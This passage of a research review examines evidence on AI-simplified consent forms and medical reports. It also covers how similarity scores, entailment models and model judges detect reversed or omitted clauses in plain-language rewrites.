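There is less evidence on consent forms. In an early study, *Use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*, Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise consent forms for cancer trials. Of 13 patients who completed a survey, 11 agreed that a summary had improved their understanding of a study they had just discussed with staff. The patients were not tested on their understanding, and an oncologist had checked and edited the summaries first, so they were not judging GPT-4's unedited work.

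Four clinicians reviewed unedited summaries of 11 other trials. They found that errors and made-up details tended to occur where the prompt asked for information that the consent form didn't contain. GPT-4 made slightly fewer errors when it extracted the relevant passages before summarising them. The clinicians still preferred the summaries written directly from the whole form in 27 of 44 comparisons, so asking people which version they prefer is evidently not a good way to find the more accurate one.

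### Simplified scan reports

More trials have used medical reports than consent forms. An MRI report informs a patient but does not bind anyone, so a mistake in a simplified version can frighten or falsely reassure the patient without changing their rights. Understanding a report is also a different task from working out whether a policy exception applies to you.

Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly assigned 803 online participants to read either a radiologist's report on a brain scan or ChatGPT 5.2's explanation of it in simple terms. The average score on a seven-point quiz was 5.61 for the original and 5.78 for the simplified version, or about one extra correct answer for every six readers. The difference was statistically significant but small, partly because readers of the original already did well.

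The sample gives some reason for caution. More than four-fifths of the participants reported a bachelor's degree or higher, but 73% had marginal or inadequate scores on a test of health literacy. Each participant received 25 cents, and some may have clicked through quickly.

People who got the clearer report were about as anxious as the others. Across all participants, those who understood the report better were somewhat more anxious, and Alarifi and colleagues suggest that clarity can make people worry more, but their randomised comparison doesn't support this.

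A German trial that asked people for their opinion found a far larger effect. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (Horr, Walther and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 100 people from a radiology waiting area in Kiel. Half read a fictitious brain MRI report and half read GPT-4o's simplified version, which two radiologists had reviewed. Participants did not know AI was involved. They rated their overall impression, which included feeling adequately informed, on a five-point scale. The simplified version averaged 4.21 and the original averaged 2.05.

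Researchers often compare results like these using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{simplified}} - \bar{x}_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

The effect size (d) was 2.10 for overall impression in the Kiel trial and about 0.12 for quiz scores in the online trial. The two trials used different reports, languages and participants, so the ratio between these numbers means little. But a hospital that only surveyed its patients could easily conclude that simplification had greatly improved their understanding when a test would show a slight improvement.

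Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested AI-simplified CT reports with 200 cancer patients. ReachMD's *AI Revolutionizes Patient Understanding of CT Reports* (2025) reports that average reading time fell from seven minutes to two and that patients found the text much easier to understand. It also gives an inaccuracy rate of 6%, but clinicians corrected the text before patients received it, so the findings apply only to AI output that a specialist has checked. One of the researchers warned in a statement from the Technical University of Munich (2025) that without such checks, patients could receive incorrect information about their illness.

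Two larger German trials, AI-INFOCARE and AI-MEDTALK, aim to recruit 300 neurosurgery patients each. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan to give half of them a human-checked AI summary of a referral or discharge document before they talk to their doctor. The main outcome is how patients rate that conversation, and only one question is about how well they understood. The researchers expected to publish results in summer 2026, but none appear to have come out by early December.

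### Where the questions come from

A comprehension test can miss an omission if its questions come from the rewrite. For example, a rewrite of the invented insurance clause might leave out the exception for policyholders in hospital. A researcher writing questions from that rewrite might ask how long you have to report a loss, how you must report it, and what is the most the insurer will pay. The rewrite answers all three questions, and nothing in it would prompt the researcher to ask about hospital.

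A fourth question, taken from the source text, concerns a policyholder who was in hospital for all 14 days after discovering a loss and wrote to the insurer on day 20. Has she lost her claim? The correct answer is no, but the rewrite implies yes. The percentages below are invented.

| Question | Correct after source text | Correct after rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 60% | 80% |
| Form of notice | 60% | 80% |
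| Maximum payment | 60% | 80% |
| Policyholder in hospital | 60% | 10% |

On the first three questions, the rewrite looks 20 points better than the source text. With the fourth included, the average for the rewrite is

$$\frac{80 + 80 + 80 + 10}{4} = 62.5$$

against 60 for the source text. The rewrite still comes out ahead, even though nine in ten of its readers would wrongly give up a valid claim. Researchers therefore need to take the questions from the source text and also publish the results for each one.

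Additions need a slightly different test. If a rewrite adds a promise to pay for a hotel and the source text never mentions hotels, someone has to notice the promise and ask readers about it. Researchers must still judge the answers against the source text.

Guidroz and colleagues rightly wrote their questions from the original texts without seeing the simplified versions. But they asked only two questions per text, so a lost exception would usually go undetected. Emanuel and colleagues asked the same 14 questions about every form. They adapted the questions from earlier surveys and concentrated on points that people often misunderstand. Using the same questions makes the three forms comparable, but it could miss an unusual risk specific to one trial. In the methods section of their MRI study, Alarifi and colleagues describe the quiz as tailored to "the presented report", so it is unclear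 whether the questions came from the radiologist's version or ChatGPT's.

Writing enough questions by hand takes a lot of work, but a model can help. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,335 multiple-choice questions directly from 91 consent forms, or about 15 per form. They asked 504 people to answer the questions using the forms. For 97.9% of the questions, the most common answer matched GPT-4's. Among the 78 most disputed questions, the researchers attributed the disagreement to GPT-4 in 17 cases and to the human readers in 27. Current models should make it practical to write a question for every exception and limit in a contract, provided that someone checks the answers.

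### Feeling informed and being informed

The studies differ in whether they measured felt understanding (how well readers say they understood the text) or tested understanding (how much they got right when tested on it).

| Study | Tested | Reported by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez and colleagues, and their follow-up with attorneys | Recall and comprehension | Attorneys' opinions of the contracts |
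| Emanuel and colleagues | 14 questions | How informed they felt, satisfaction with the form |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Two questions per text | Confidence, ease |
| Gao and colleagues, patient survey | Nothing | Whether the summary helped |
| Alarifi and colleagues | Seven-point quiz | Anxiety |
| Horr and colleagues | Nothing | Clarity, trust, usability, overall impression |
| Hasani and colleagues (planned) | Nothing | Understanding, quality of the conversation |

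The lay readers in Le's Vietnamese study also gave only ratings. Ratings can help show whether people will read a text at all, but they are a poor substitute for a test of understanding. Among people who read Emanuel's long form, 93% felt well informed, but only 31% could name the drug's most common risk.

Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, measured how well 275 Romanian adults felt they understood a description of a medical procedure and how well they actually understood it. The correlation between the two was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who felt they understood tended to score higher, but there were many exceptions. How well people thought they knew medical terms was not significantly related to their scores.

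A rewrite can also make people surer of their answers without making them much more accurate. In Google's experiment, simplified text raised confidence in most subject areas, including law, and did so more consistently than it raised accuracy. Someone who reads that she has 14 days to report a loss, and sees no exceptions, has good reason to feel certain.

The closest evidence on whether readers notice missing content comes from Emanuel's short form, which had 81% fewer words than the long one. Some readers noticed that it lacked detail, since 14.5% wanted more about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% for the long form. But 78% said they had received all the information they wanted, against 85% for the long form, a difference that could be due to chance. If most people are satisfied with a form cut by four-fifths, they are unlikely to notice that a single exception is missing. A direct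 test would remove one exception from an otherwise faithful rewrite and ask readers to apply the rule to a case that depends on that exception.

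## How automatic scores respond when a clause is reversed

Asking readers about every exception in a policy takes time, and so does having law students compare the policy with its rewrite. A company that rewrites thousands of clauses will want a program to score the rewrites instead. Most such scores barely change when a single altered word turns a duty into a permission. One kind changes sharply, but it would have failed a check that researchers use to judge how good a score is.

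### Four ways to compare two texts

Take a short source text, a version with one word changed, and a plain-language version.

Suppose an insurance policy states, "The insured must notify the insurer within 14 days." Changing "must" to "may" reverses the clause by making notice optional. A plain-language version, "You must tell us within 14 days," keeps the requirement.

A useful score would be much higher for the plain version than for the reversed one, which cancels the duty. The plain version keeps the duty, assuming that "you" and "us" mean the insured and the insurer.

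Word overlap does the opposite. One common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two texts together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The source and the reversed version share 7 of 9 words, for a score of 0.78, while the source and the plain version share 4 of 11, for a score of 0.36. BLEU and ROUGE, two long-standing scores for translations and summaries, also count shared runs of words, but they too can score a reversed clause higher than a plain rewrite.

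Embedding similarity allows for synonyms. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a direction in space, and texts about similar things tend to point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

This raises the plain version's score, because "tell" and "notify" mean much the same. It does little to lower the reversed version's score, because that version is still about an insured person, an insurer and a 14-day limit. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) gives the example of "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia" and "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine", which are very similar by this standard but report quite different events.

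Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare texts word by word instead. A language model first gives each word its own vector, which depends on the words around it. The program then finds the most similar word in the other text and averages these best matches. Averaging over the words of the source text gives recall ($R$), which should fall when the rewrite omits something. Averaging over the words of the rewrite gives precision ($P$), which should fall when the rewrite adds something. The usual score, $F$, combines them:

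$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \, x_i \cdot y_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \, x_i \cdot y_j \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $x_i$ are the word vectors of the source text and $y_j$ those of the rewrite, all scaled to length 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best match for "must" is "may" at 0.90, since the two words appear in similar contexts, and that the other eight words match at 0.99. Recall is then $(8 \times 0.99 + 0.90)/9 = 0.98$. The word that changes the meaning counts for only a ninth of the score, and would count for less in a longer sentence.

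An entailment model takes two texts in order and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second (meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too), contradicts it, or does neither. Running the model in both directions distinguishes additions from omissions. If the source does not entail the rewrite, the rewrite has added something the source does not support, and if the rewrite does not entail the source, it has left something out.

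Changes of modality fit this scheme well. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, specifies in its annotation guidelines that a permission does not imply an obligation. An obligation does normally imply a permission, since someone who must do a thing may do it. If a rewrite replaces "must" with "may", the source therefore still implies the rewrite, but the rewrite does not imply the source, and the change looks like the omission of a duty. If it replaces "may" with "must", only the rewrite implies the source, and the change looks like an addition. Taking the lower of the two entailment probabilities should catch both changes.

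However, strict entailment can penalize plain language. The plain version doesn't establish that "you" are the insured, so a model that relies only on the two sentences could reject a good rewrite.

### JUDGEBERT and its two sanity checks

Beauchemin and colleagues wanted a score that reflected legal judgment, so they trained CamemBERTv2, a French language model with 112 million parameters, to predict the average ratings that five law students had given to the rewritten insurance passages in FrJUDGE. The resulting score, JUDGEBERT, had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' average ratings on passages held back from training. BERTScore, the best of the existing scores they tried, reached 0.46, although they ran a version built for English on French text.

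They also set two minimum requirements that need no human ratings. A sentence should score at least 99% when paired with itself and at most 1% when paired with an unrelated sentence. To make the second check reasonably hard, they paired a sentence from Quebec's *Automobile Insurance Act* with one from the province's road safety code, so that both were in legal language, and kept only pairs with little wording in common.

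Several existing scores passed the first check every time, but none passed the second on more than 2 of 297 pairs (0.67%). JUDGEBERT failed both checks completely when trained only on the students' ratings. It passed both on every pair after the team added 594 pairs of identical or unrelated texts to its training data. The added pairs taught it the right answers at the two ends of the scale, but they include no example of a small edit that changes the legal meaning.

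Adding pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated sentences to the test data also raised the correlations. JUDGEBERT's rose from 0.74 to 0.97, BERTScore's from 0.46 to 0.94, and a general embedding measure's from 0.13 to 0.92. The embedding measure could hardly rank real rewrites, but it came close to JUDGEBERT once these pairs made up most of the test, so JUDGEBERT's 0.97 is not much evidence that it handles legal text well.

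Beauchemin and colleagues report that JUDGEBERT never rated a rewrite higher than the students did. That would be valuable, because a score that is too high lets bad rewrites through. But it is hard to believe, because a model trained to predict averages normally predicts too high for some rewrites and too low for others. When Baral fitted other scores to the same ratings, the results were too high for 44% to 49% of rewrites.

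### Reversing a statute by one word

In September 2026, Baral objected to the two checks, which use an identical pair and an unrelated pair. The wording and the legal meaning both change completely from one pair to the other, so passing both checks cannot show whether a score measures wording or meaning. Any score that rises with word overlap can pass, given a suitable scale.

A simple program can give a score of 10 when the Jaccard index is 1, a score of 0 when it is 0.3 or lower, and linearly interpolated scores in between. This program passes both checks, but it gives the reversed insurance clause 6.8 out of 10 and the faithful plain version 0.9.

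LexFlip is a test set that keeps the wording nearly fixed and changes the law. Its source sentences come from the same two Quebec statutes, and each gets one small edit. Most of the edits belong to six families:

- *doit* (must) and *peut* (may) change places
- the insured becomes the insurer, or the reverse
- a "not" disappears
- an amount grows tenfold
- "all the" becomes "certain"
- "before" and "after" change places

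These families supply 310 of the 373 edits. The rest change either a connective, such as "and" to "or", or the class of thing that a rule covers. An automatic filter removed edits that made the French ungrammatical, since bad grammar could otherwise affect the scores. The average Jaccard index between a sentence and its edited version is 0.93, equivalent to swapping one word in a sentence of about 28 different words.

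For each sentence $s$, Baral computed three scores: with itself, with the edited version $s'$, and with an unrelated sentence $u$. The margin is the share of a score's own range that it uses on the edit:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s,s) - m(s,s')}{m(s,s) - m(s,u)}$$

A margin of 1 means that the score treats the reversed clause like an unrelated sentence, and 0 means that it treats it like an exact copy. Dividing by the range makes scores comparable, because many of them never come near zero even for unrelated texts. For BERTScore based on CamemBERTv2, the margin is

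$$\frac{1.000 - 0.982}{1.000 - 0.193} = \frac{0.018}{0.807} \approx 0.022$$

and for two-way entailment, which takes the lower of the two directions, it is

$$\frac{0.784 - 0.265}{0.784 - 0.010} = \frac{0.519}{0.774} \approx 0.670$$

| Score | Same sentence | Edited sentence | Unrelated sentence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Entailment, rewrite to source | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
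| Entailment, source to rewrite | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| Model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, an embedding measure | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Length difference | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

Baral tested seven embedding and BERTScore variants, with margins from 0.022 to 0.039. All seven did worse than plain word overlap. These metrics are used because they give credit for synonyms, but this also makes them penalize less when "may" replaces "must". BERTScore's recall alone, which should catch omissions better, had a margin of 0.023.

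Checking entailment in both directions works better than checking either direction alone, as expected if many of the edits break entailment in only one direction.

All seven of those variants ranked the exact copy above the edited sentence every time. But a checker reviewing a real rewrite has no exact copy to compare it with, and must judge from a score of 0.98 alone whether the rewrite is good enough. Entailment ranked the pair correctly on 93.3% of sentences, so it missed about 25 of the 373 edits.

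Entailment also fails the first sanity check. Every sentence entails itself, but the model gave this an average probability of only 0.78, and reached 99% on just 1.3% of sentences. Baral advises reporting this result without using it to exclude a score. It is still a defect, because a model that gives exact copies such low probabilities will probably flag many faithful rewrites as changes in meaning.

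Some kinds of drift are much harder to detect than others. Averaged over all 13 scores, the margin was 0.333 for a deleted "not" and only 0.035 for swapping insurer and insured, although the test included only 14 such swaps. More than half of the edits (193) exchange "must" and "may", so the overall margins mainly reflect that change.

For amounts, a score that compares numbers directly does better. The tenfold increases had an average margin of 0.256. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, who test models on writing Chinese court judgments, extract each fine and compare it with the correct one:

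$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

A fine ten times too large scores 0.1 on this measure, however similar the surrounding text is.

### A model judge limited by its rubric

A model judge is a language model that grades text according to written instructions. Baral gave DeepSeek's chat model the law students' ten-point scale from FrJUDGE and averaged five scores for each pair. The judge gave exact copies 10.00 and unrelated sentences 1.06, which is close to ideal. Reversed clauses averaged 6.69, for a margin of $(10 - 6.69)/(10 - 1.06) = 0.370$.

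The scale explains much of this leniency. The judge takes off one point per error, so if it starts from 10, it gives a 9 to a clause that says "may" in place of "must". The average score was below 9, so the judge must often have started from a lower bracket or found more than one error, but the rule still raises scores.

To test this explanation, Baral kept the same model but changed the instructions. With the students' rubric, the margin in this comparison was 0.421. With a bare instruction that left out the four types of error, it rose to 0.687, slightly above the margin for two-way entailment. Asking the same question again changed the margin by only 0.002, so the increase came from the wording of the prompt. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the original prompt for a judge of clinical notes included an instruction not to flag omissions.

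Under every set of instructions, the judge scored a reversal lower when it turned a duty into a permission than when it did the opposite. Replacing *doit* with *peut* received an average of 4.72, while replacing *peut* with *doit* received 8.02. Baral concludes that the scores reflected how serious a change seemed, rather than whether the legal force was the same. The judge's ranking of seriousness is also questionable, because if "you may ask for a second valuation" becomes "you must ask for a second valuation", a policyholder might think she has no claim until she has paid for one.

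### Length predicts the students' ratings

Baral also ran the scores on FrJUDGE itself and found that word counts alone predicted the students' ratings fairly well. Length difference, the difference in word count between the source text and the rewrite, had a correlation of 0.641 with the average rating, and smaller differences went with higher ratings. This correlation was stronger than that of any embedding measure, BERTScore variant or entailment score.

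| Score | Correlation with average rating | LexFlip margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Length difference | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| One student, against the other four | 0.597 | not tested |
| BERTScore (FlauBERT) | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| LaBSE | 0.409 | 0.039 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.395 | 0.670 |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 0.303 | 0.079 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 0.291 | 0.022 |

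To get the figure of 0.597, Baral set aside one student at a time, correlated that student's ratings with the average of the other four, and then averaged the five results. It may seem odd that a word count could beat a trained student. But the students disagreed a great deal, and averaging their ratings cancels much of the noise, while each student's own ratings keep all of it. The Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If two students' ratings correlate at $r$ on average, the reliability of an average of five is

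$$\frac{5r}{1+4r}$$

Baral puts this reliability at 0.811, which implies an $r$ of about 0.46. A perfect automatic score could then reach a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.811} = 0.90$. Even the model judge's 0.755 is below that limit, and it does not show that the judge is better than a lawyer.

Length predicts the score because omissions were the most common error. A rewrite that leaves out three things is usually shorter and loses three points. The 100-token cap may have strengthened this link by making some rewrites both short and incomplete.

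A one-word reversal loses only one point under the rubric and doesn't change the text's length. Detecting one therefore does little to improve a score's correlation with FrJUDGE, and a developer who picks the score with the highest correlation could end up with one that only compares word counts. Across all 13 scores, Baral found a rank correlation of 0.24 between correlation and margin. The 95% interval, from −0.39 to 0.75, is too wide to show whether the two are related in general. However, length difference has the second-highest correlation and the lowest margin, while two-way entailment has a middling correlation and the highest margin.

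This makes JUDGEBERT's 0.74 less impressive. Its typical error was 1.72 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 1.85 for length difference after Baral converted it to the same scale. The tests were similar but may not have used the same passages. Baral's LexFlip results don't include JUDGEBERT, so its margin there is unknown. The version that passes the sanity checks would need a different test because it was trained on sentences from the same two statutes.

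Length could also partly explain the model judge's correlation. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) altered summaries in controlled ways and found that most ratings by model judges were strongly sensitive to length.

### The missing control

Baral labels LexFlip's edits by definition, counting every swap of "must" and "may" as a change in the law, and no lawyer rated them. Labeling by definition is reasonable for a deleted "not" or a tenfold fine, but less certain for some statutes where "may" gives an official a power that courts would expect the official to use. The edits also come from templates, so a developer could train a score to respond to a dozen word pairs and get an excellent margin without improving its detection of other drift.

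A more serious gap is that the test includes no harmless edits, such as replacing *doit* with *est tenu de* (is required to), which keeps the duty. If the entailment score fell nearly as far for that edit as for *peut*, its margin of 0.670 would mostly reflect sensitivity to any change in wording.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence in the question changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of bias. They recommend using as a control a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text as the edit under study. Baral cites their work and leaves such a control to the next version of LexFlip.

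A test of how automatic scores respond to reversed clauses might give worrying results, because some scores appear to change even when only the wording does. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) asked GPT-4o to reword summaries without changing their meaning, including summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights. Two entailment-based scores shifted moderately. AlignScore, which is partly trained on entailment, fell sharply when the legal summaries were paraphrased. People did not check the rewordings, so a few of the drops may reflect real changes in meaning.

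Chen and Eger's results are more encouraging. They tested whether each score rated a correct paraphrase above a near-copy of the original that contained an error, such as a wrong number or name. For content errors, their entailment scores did so 92% of the time and BERTScore 61%. This test does include harmless rewording, though of general text such as news. The same entailment scores matched human ratings of translations less well than BERTScore did, with correlations of about 0.45 against 0.62. Combining other scores with entailment, weighted at 20% to 30%, improved them on both tests.

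Entailment models may also have had an advantage on LexFlip because their training data contain many similar contrasts, such as "all" and "some", or a sentence with and without "not". As Baral concedes, the model may recognise the form of these edits without being sensitive to their legal effect. A rewrite that dropped an exception for hospital patients would be a harder test.

### Faithful rewrites that share few words

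Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, published a month before LexFlip, supplies the faithful rewrites that LexFlip lacks. The audit covers software that accepts or rejects a text according to whether its embedding similarity to another text passes a fixed threshold. It used short software and clinical instructions, and compared each one with four kinds of variant. For the insurance clause, they might look like this:

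| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | The insured must inform the insurer within 14 days. | Tell us no more than two weeks later. |
| Opposite instruction | The insured need not notify the insurer within 14 days. | There is no deadline for letting us know. |

People usually reverse a clause by changing a word or two, but replace most of the wording when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's material, natural reversals had an average Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. Plain-language rewriting consists largely of restatement, so word-based scores are least reliable on the texts it produces.

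Frias measured how well each embedding model separated faithful from reversed versions using AUROC, the chance that a random faithful version scores higher than a random reversal. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the reversals were worded much like the original and the faithful versions were worded very differently, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests and never above 0.04, which means the reversals almost always scored higher.

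Comparing versions with equal overlap was fairer and gave AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815. The two strongest models had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 for distinguishing a reversal from a close paraphrase. Embeddings carry some information about whether an instruction has changed, but differences in wording usually mask it. A single threshold is also hard to set, because the best one depends on how much the text was reworded.

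One of the audited programs was in real use as a guard against rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. It flagged rewrites with a similarity score below 0.60 and caught none of the 56 edits that broke the meaning. An edit that changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness scored 0.9608. The harmful edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so moving the threshold would hardly have helped. The guard did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities, both of which matter a great deal in a contract.

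Frias then replaced the embedding comparison with an entailment model. AUROC was 0.831 on the first set of texts but 0.533, close to chance, on a set written separately. This conflicts with entailment's success on LexFlip, but the second set had only 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful rewrites, and the 95% interval is 0.36 to 0.71. The whole audit is small, with 10 pairs in each cell of the four-way design, and it relies on one person's labels and texts generated by a single model. Still, it shows that a good margin on one-word edits may not carry over to rewritten text. On present evidence, entailment is the most promising of the automatic scores, but nobody has shown that it can be used to approve a plain-language contract.

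Medical researchers still use similarity as evidence that a rewrite has kept the original's content. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* sets a quality threshold of 0.7 for cosine similarity. The AI versions averaged 0.749 and the human versions 0.767, both above the threshold. *Bridging the Health Literacy Gap for Patients With Oral Cancer* reports, under the heading "Content Fidelity", how many short strings of letters the original and rewritten leaflets share.

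*Autonomous Assessment of Medical Consent Forms* presents a tool that compares a form with reference texts in nine categories, including serious risks, and counts a match when cosine similarity is above 0.60. It uses a different embedding model from the guard that Frias audited, so the results may differ. But a form stating that an operation carries no risk of permanent weakness could easily score above 0.60 against a reference text stating that the risk exists.

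## Checking a rewrite item by item

A rewrite that has lost an exception can still get a high similarity score, because the score covers the whole text at once. The alternative is to check each item separately. A checker lists every duty, right, condition, exception, amount, deadline and risk in the source text, then looks for each one in the rewrite. The checker also looks in the source text for the basis of each statement in the rewrite. The first check finds omissions, the second finds additions, and both can find changed items.

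Nobody appears to have measured how well item-by-item checking works on rewritten contracts, statutes or consent forms. The closest evidence comes from plain-language summaries of medical research, and the rest comes from related tasks, such as checking clinical notes against conversations and finding deliberately inserted faults in contracts.

### A worked inventory

Suppose a model rewrites the invented water-damage clause from the first section like this:

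> If a leaking pipe causes you a loss, you must tell us in writing within 14 days of finding the loss. If you do not, we will not pay for it. Our helpline can extend this deadline. The most we will pay in any year is 10,000 dollars.

| Item in the source text | In the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The insured must notify the insurer | "you must tell us" | Kept |
| The notice must be in writing | "in writing" | Kept |
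| The deadline is 14 days from discovering the loss | "within 14 days of finding the loss" | Kept |
| A late notice loses the claim | "we will not pay for it" | Kept |
| Exception for an insured in hospital throughout the 14 days | Nothing | Omitted |
| The cap is 10,000 dollars for any one loss | "in any year" | Changed |

The rewrite keeps four of the six items. Someone who read only the rewrite and had two burst pipes in a year would expect at most 10,000 dollars in total, although the policy allows up to 10,000 dollars for each. The sentence about the helpline matches nothing in the table, so only the second pass would find it.

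The count depends on how finely the checker divides the text. Merging the first four rows into one would change the same rewrite's score from four out of six to one out of three, so percentages are comparable only if they come from the same list. In a consent form, it makes sense to list the name, likelihood, severity and duration of each complication separately. If the list included only names, a rewrite that named every complication but called them all "rare" would get full marks.

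A checker also has to find the passage that deals with each item, which is harder when the rewrite has moved text around. *RegTrack* (2026) tests this skill on changes in regulations, using 4,772 pairs of provisions that people matched and labelled. Language models did well at naming the kind of change when given the right pair. When the task included finding the pair, smaller models trained on specialised text were the most reliable. It may therefore help to match the clauses first, then ask what changed.

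### Recall and severity

Recall is the share of the source text's items that survive:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{items kept unchanged}}{\text{items in the source text}}$$

Suppose a consent form for a thyroid operation lists 20 risks, and two rewrites each keep 18. Both omit bruising, but rewrite A also omits a sore throat, while rewrite B also omits permanent damage to the voice. Recall is 18/20, or 90%, for both, but a singer who would refuse the operation because of the risk to her voice would learn of it only from rewrite A.

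Giving serious risks more weight helps only somewhat. If each serious risk counts for 10 points and each of the others for 1, the form is worth 56 points. Rewrite A keeps 54 of them (96%) and rewrite B keeps 45 (80%). But a third rewrite that kept every serious risk and lost 11 minor ones would also score 45. The weighted score therefore doesn't distinguish a form missing many minor risks from one missing the most important risk.

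| | Risks kept | Weighted score | Serious risks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A | 18 of 20 | 96% | None |
| Rewrite B | 18 of 20 | 80% | Permanent damage to the voice |
| Third rewrite | 9 of 20 | 80% | None |

A checker should act on the last column, recording the severity of each loss separately from the number of losses and rejecting any rewrite that loses a serious item. Narayanan and Singh similarly grade each new contract clause by its worst defect.

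Grading severity is unreliable without written criteria. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an August 2026 study of clinical notes, two leading models graded the importance of the same medical details and hardly agreed more than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, agreement between a different pair of models was 0.66. Grades also assume a typical patient, so a slight loss of high notes might reasonably be graded as minor and still be decisive for a singer.

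### Checks that ask questions

Some automatic measures check a text by turning its statements into questions. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) does this for plain-language summaries of medical research. It picks out a key phrase from each sentence of the summary, writes a question that the phrase answers, and has another model answer the question from the original abstract. If that answer differs from the phrase, the summary has probably changed something.

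For the insurance clause, one question might be "How many days do you have to report a loss?" If the policy gives 14 and the rewrite gives 40, the answers differ even though the sentences are nearly identical. The question isolates a detail that would have little effect on a similarity score for the whole sentence. But the method of You and Guo compares the answers using BERTScore, which may well rate "14 days" and "40 days" as similar.

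You and Guo also had to check explanations that the source doesn't contain. People with biomedical training labelled 2,740 sentences from summaries written by the researchers themselves, and classed 44% as added explanation, such as background or a definition. About two-thirds of those could not be confirmed from the abstract. PlainQAFact therefore also checks such sentences against medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. This is a sensible way to check a definition of "bronchodilator", but not a claim that an insurer will pay for a hotel. In a binding text, an added right or duty needs support from the document itself or from the law.

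In the main test, PlainQAFact scored an AUROC of 0.964 at distinguishing accurate summaries from versions that GPT-4o had made false. When You and Guo ran it on whole summaries instead of one sentence at a time, AUROC fell to 0.847, which is some of the best direct evidence for checking in small pieces.

The test was easy in one respect, because GPT-4o had falsified every sentence in the false versions. A measure that detects a summary with 14 wrong sentences may miss one with a single wrong deadline. On summaries written by language models, where people had identified the errors, PlainQAFact's AUROC was only 0.661. This figure is rough because the set had 33 false summaries and its labels were incomplete. Asking GPT-4o for a judgment gave an AUROC of 0.992 on the first test and 0.757 on the second.

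PlainQAFact takes its questions from the summary, so it misses omissions, just as a comprehension test written from a rewrite does. An older measure, QuestEval, generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them, which is the right way to find lost content. It did poorly on the falsified summaries (0.701) and best of all the measures on the model-written ones (0.864). Neither set had planted omissions, though, so these results don't show how many lost facts it would catch.

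### Why model judges overlook omissions

The clinical-notes study is the most thorough test of whether a model judge can detect omissions. Its notes are write-ups of conversations between doctors and patients, the usual task of AI scribes, so they are selective summaries rather than rewrites. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, identical except for one planted error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact established in the conversation, and in 202 they added or altered one.

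The first test compared eight simple judges, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the faulty note below the intact version, counting ties as half, so that guessing gives 0.5. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

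The researchers also tested three versions of the prompt for a judge that their company uses. The original included the line "omissions are NOT errors". One variant deleted the line, and another told the judge to report omissions. The table compares all three versions with the two methods that worked best.

| Method | Score on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
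| Original prompt | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Line about omissions deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| List of facts, one verdict for each | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts, then checks them | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

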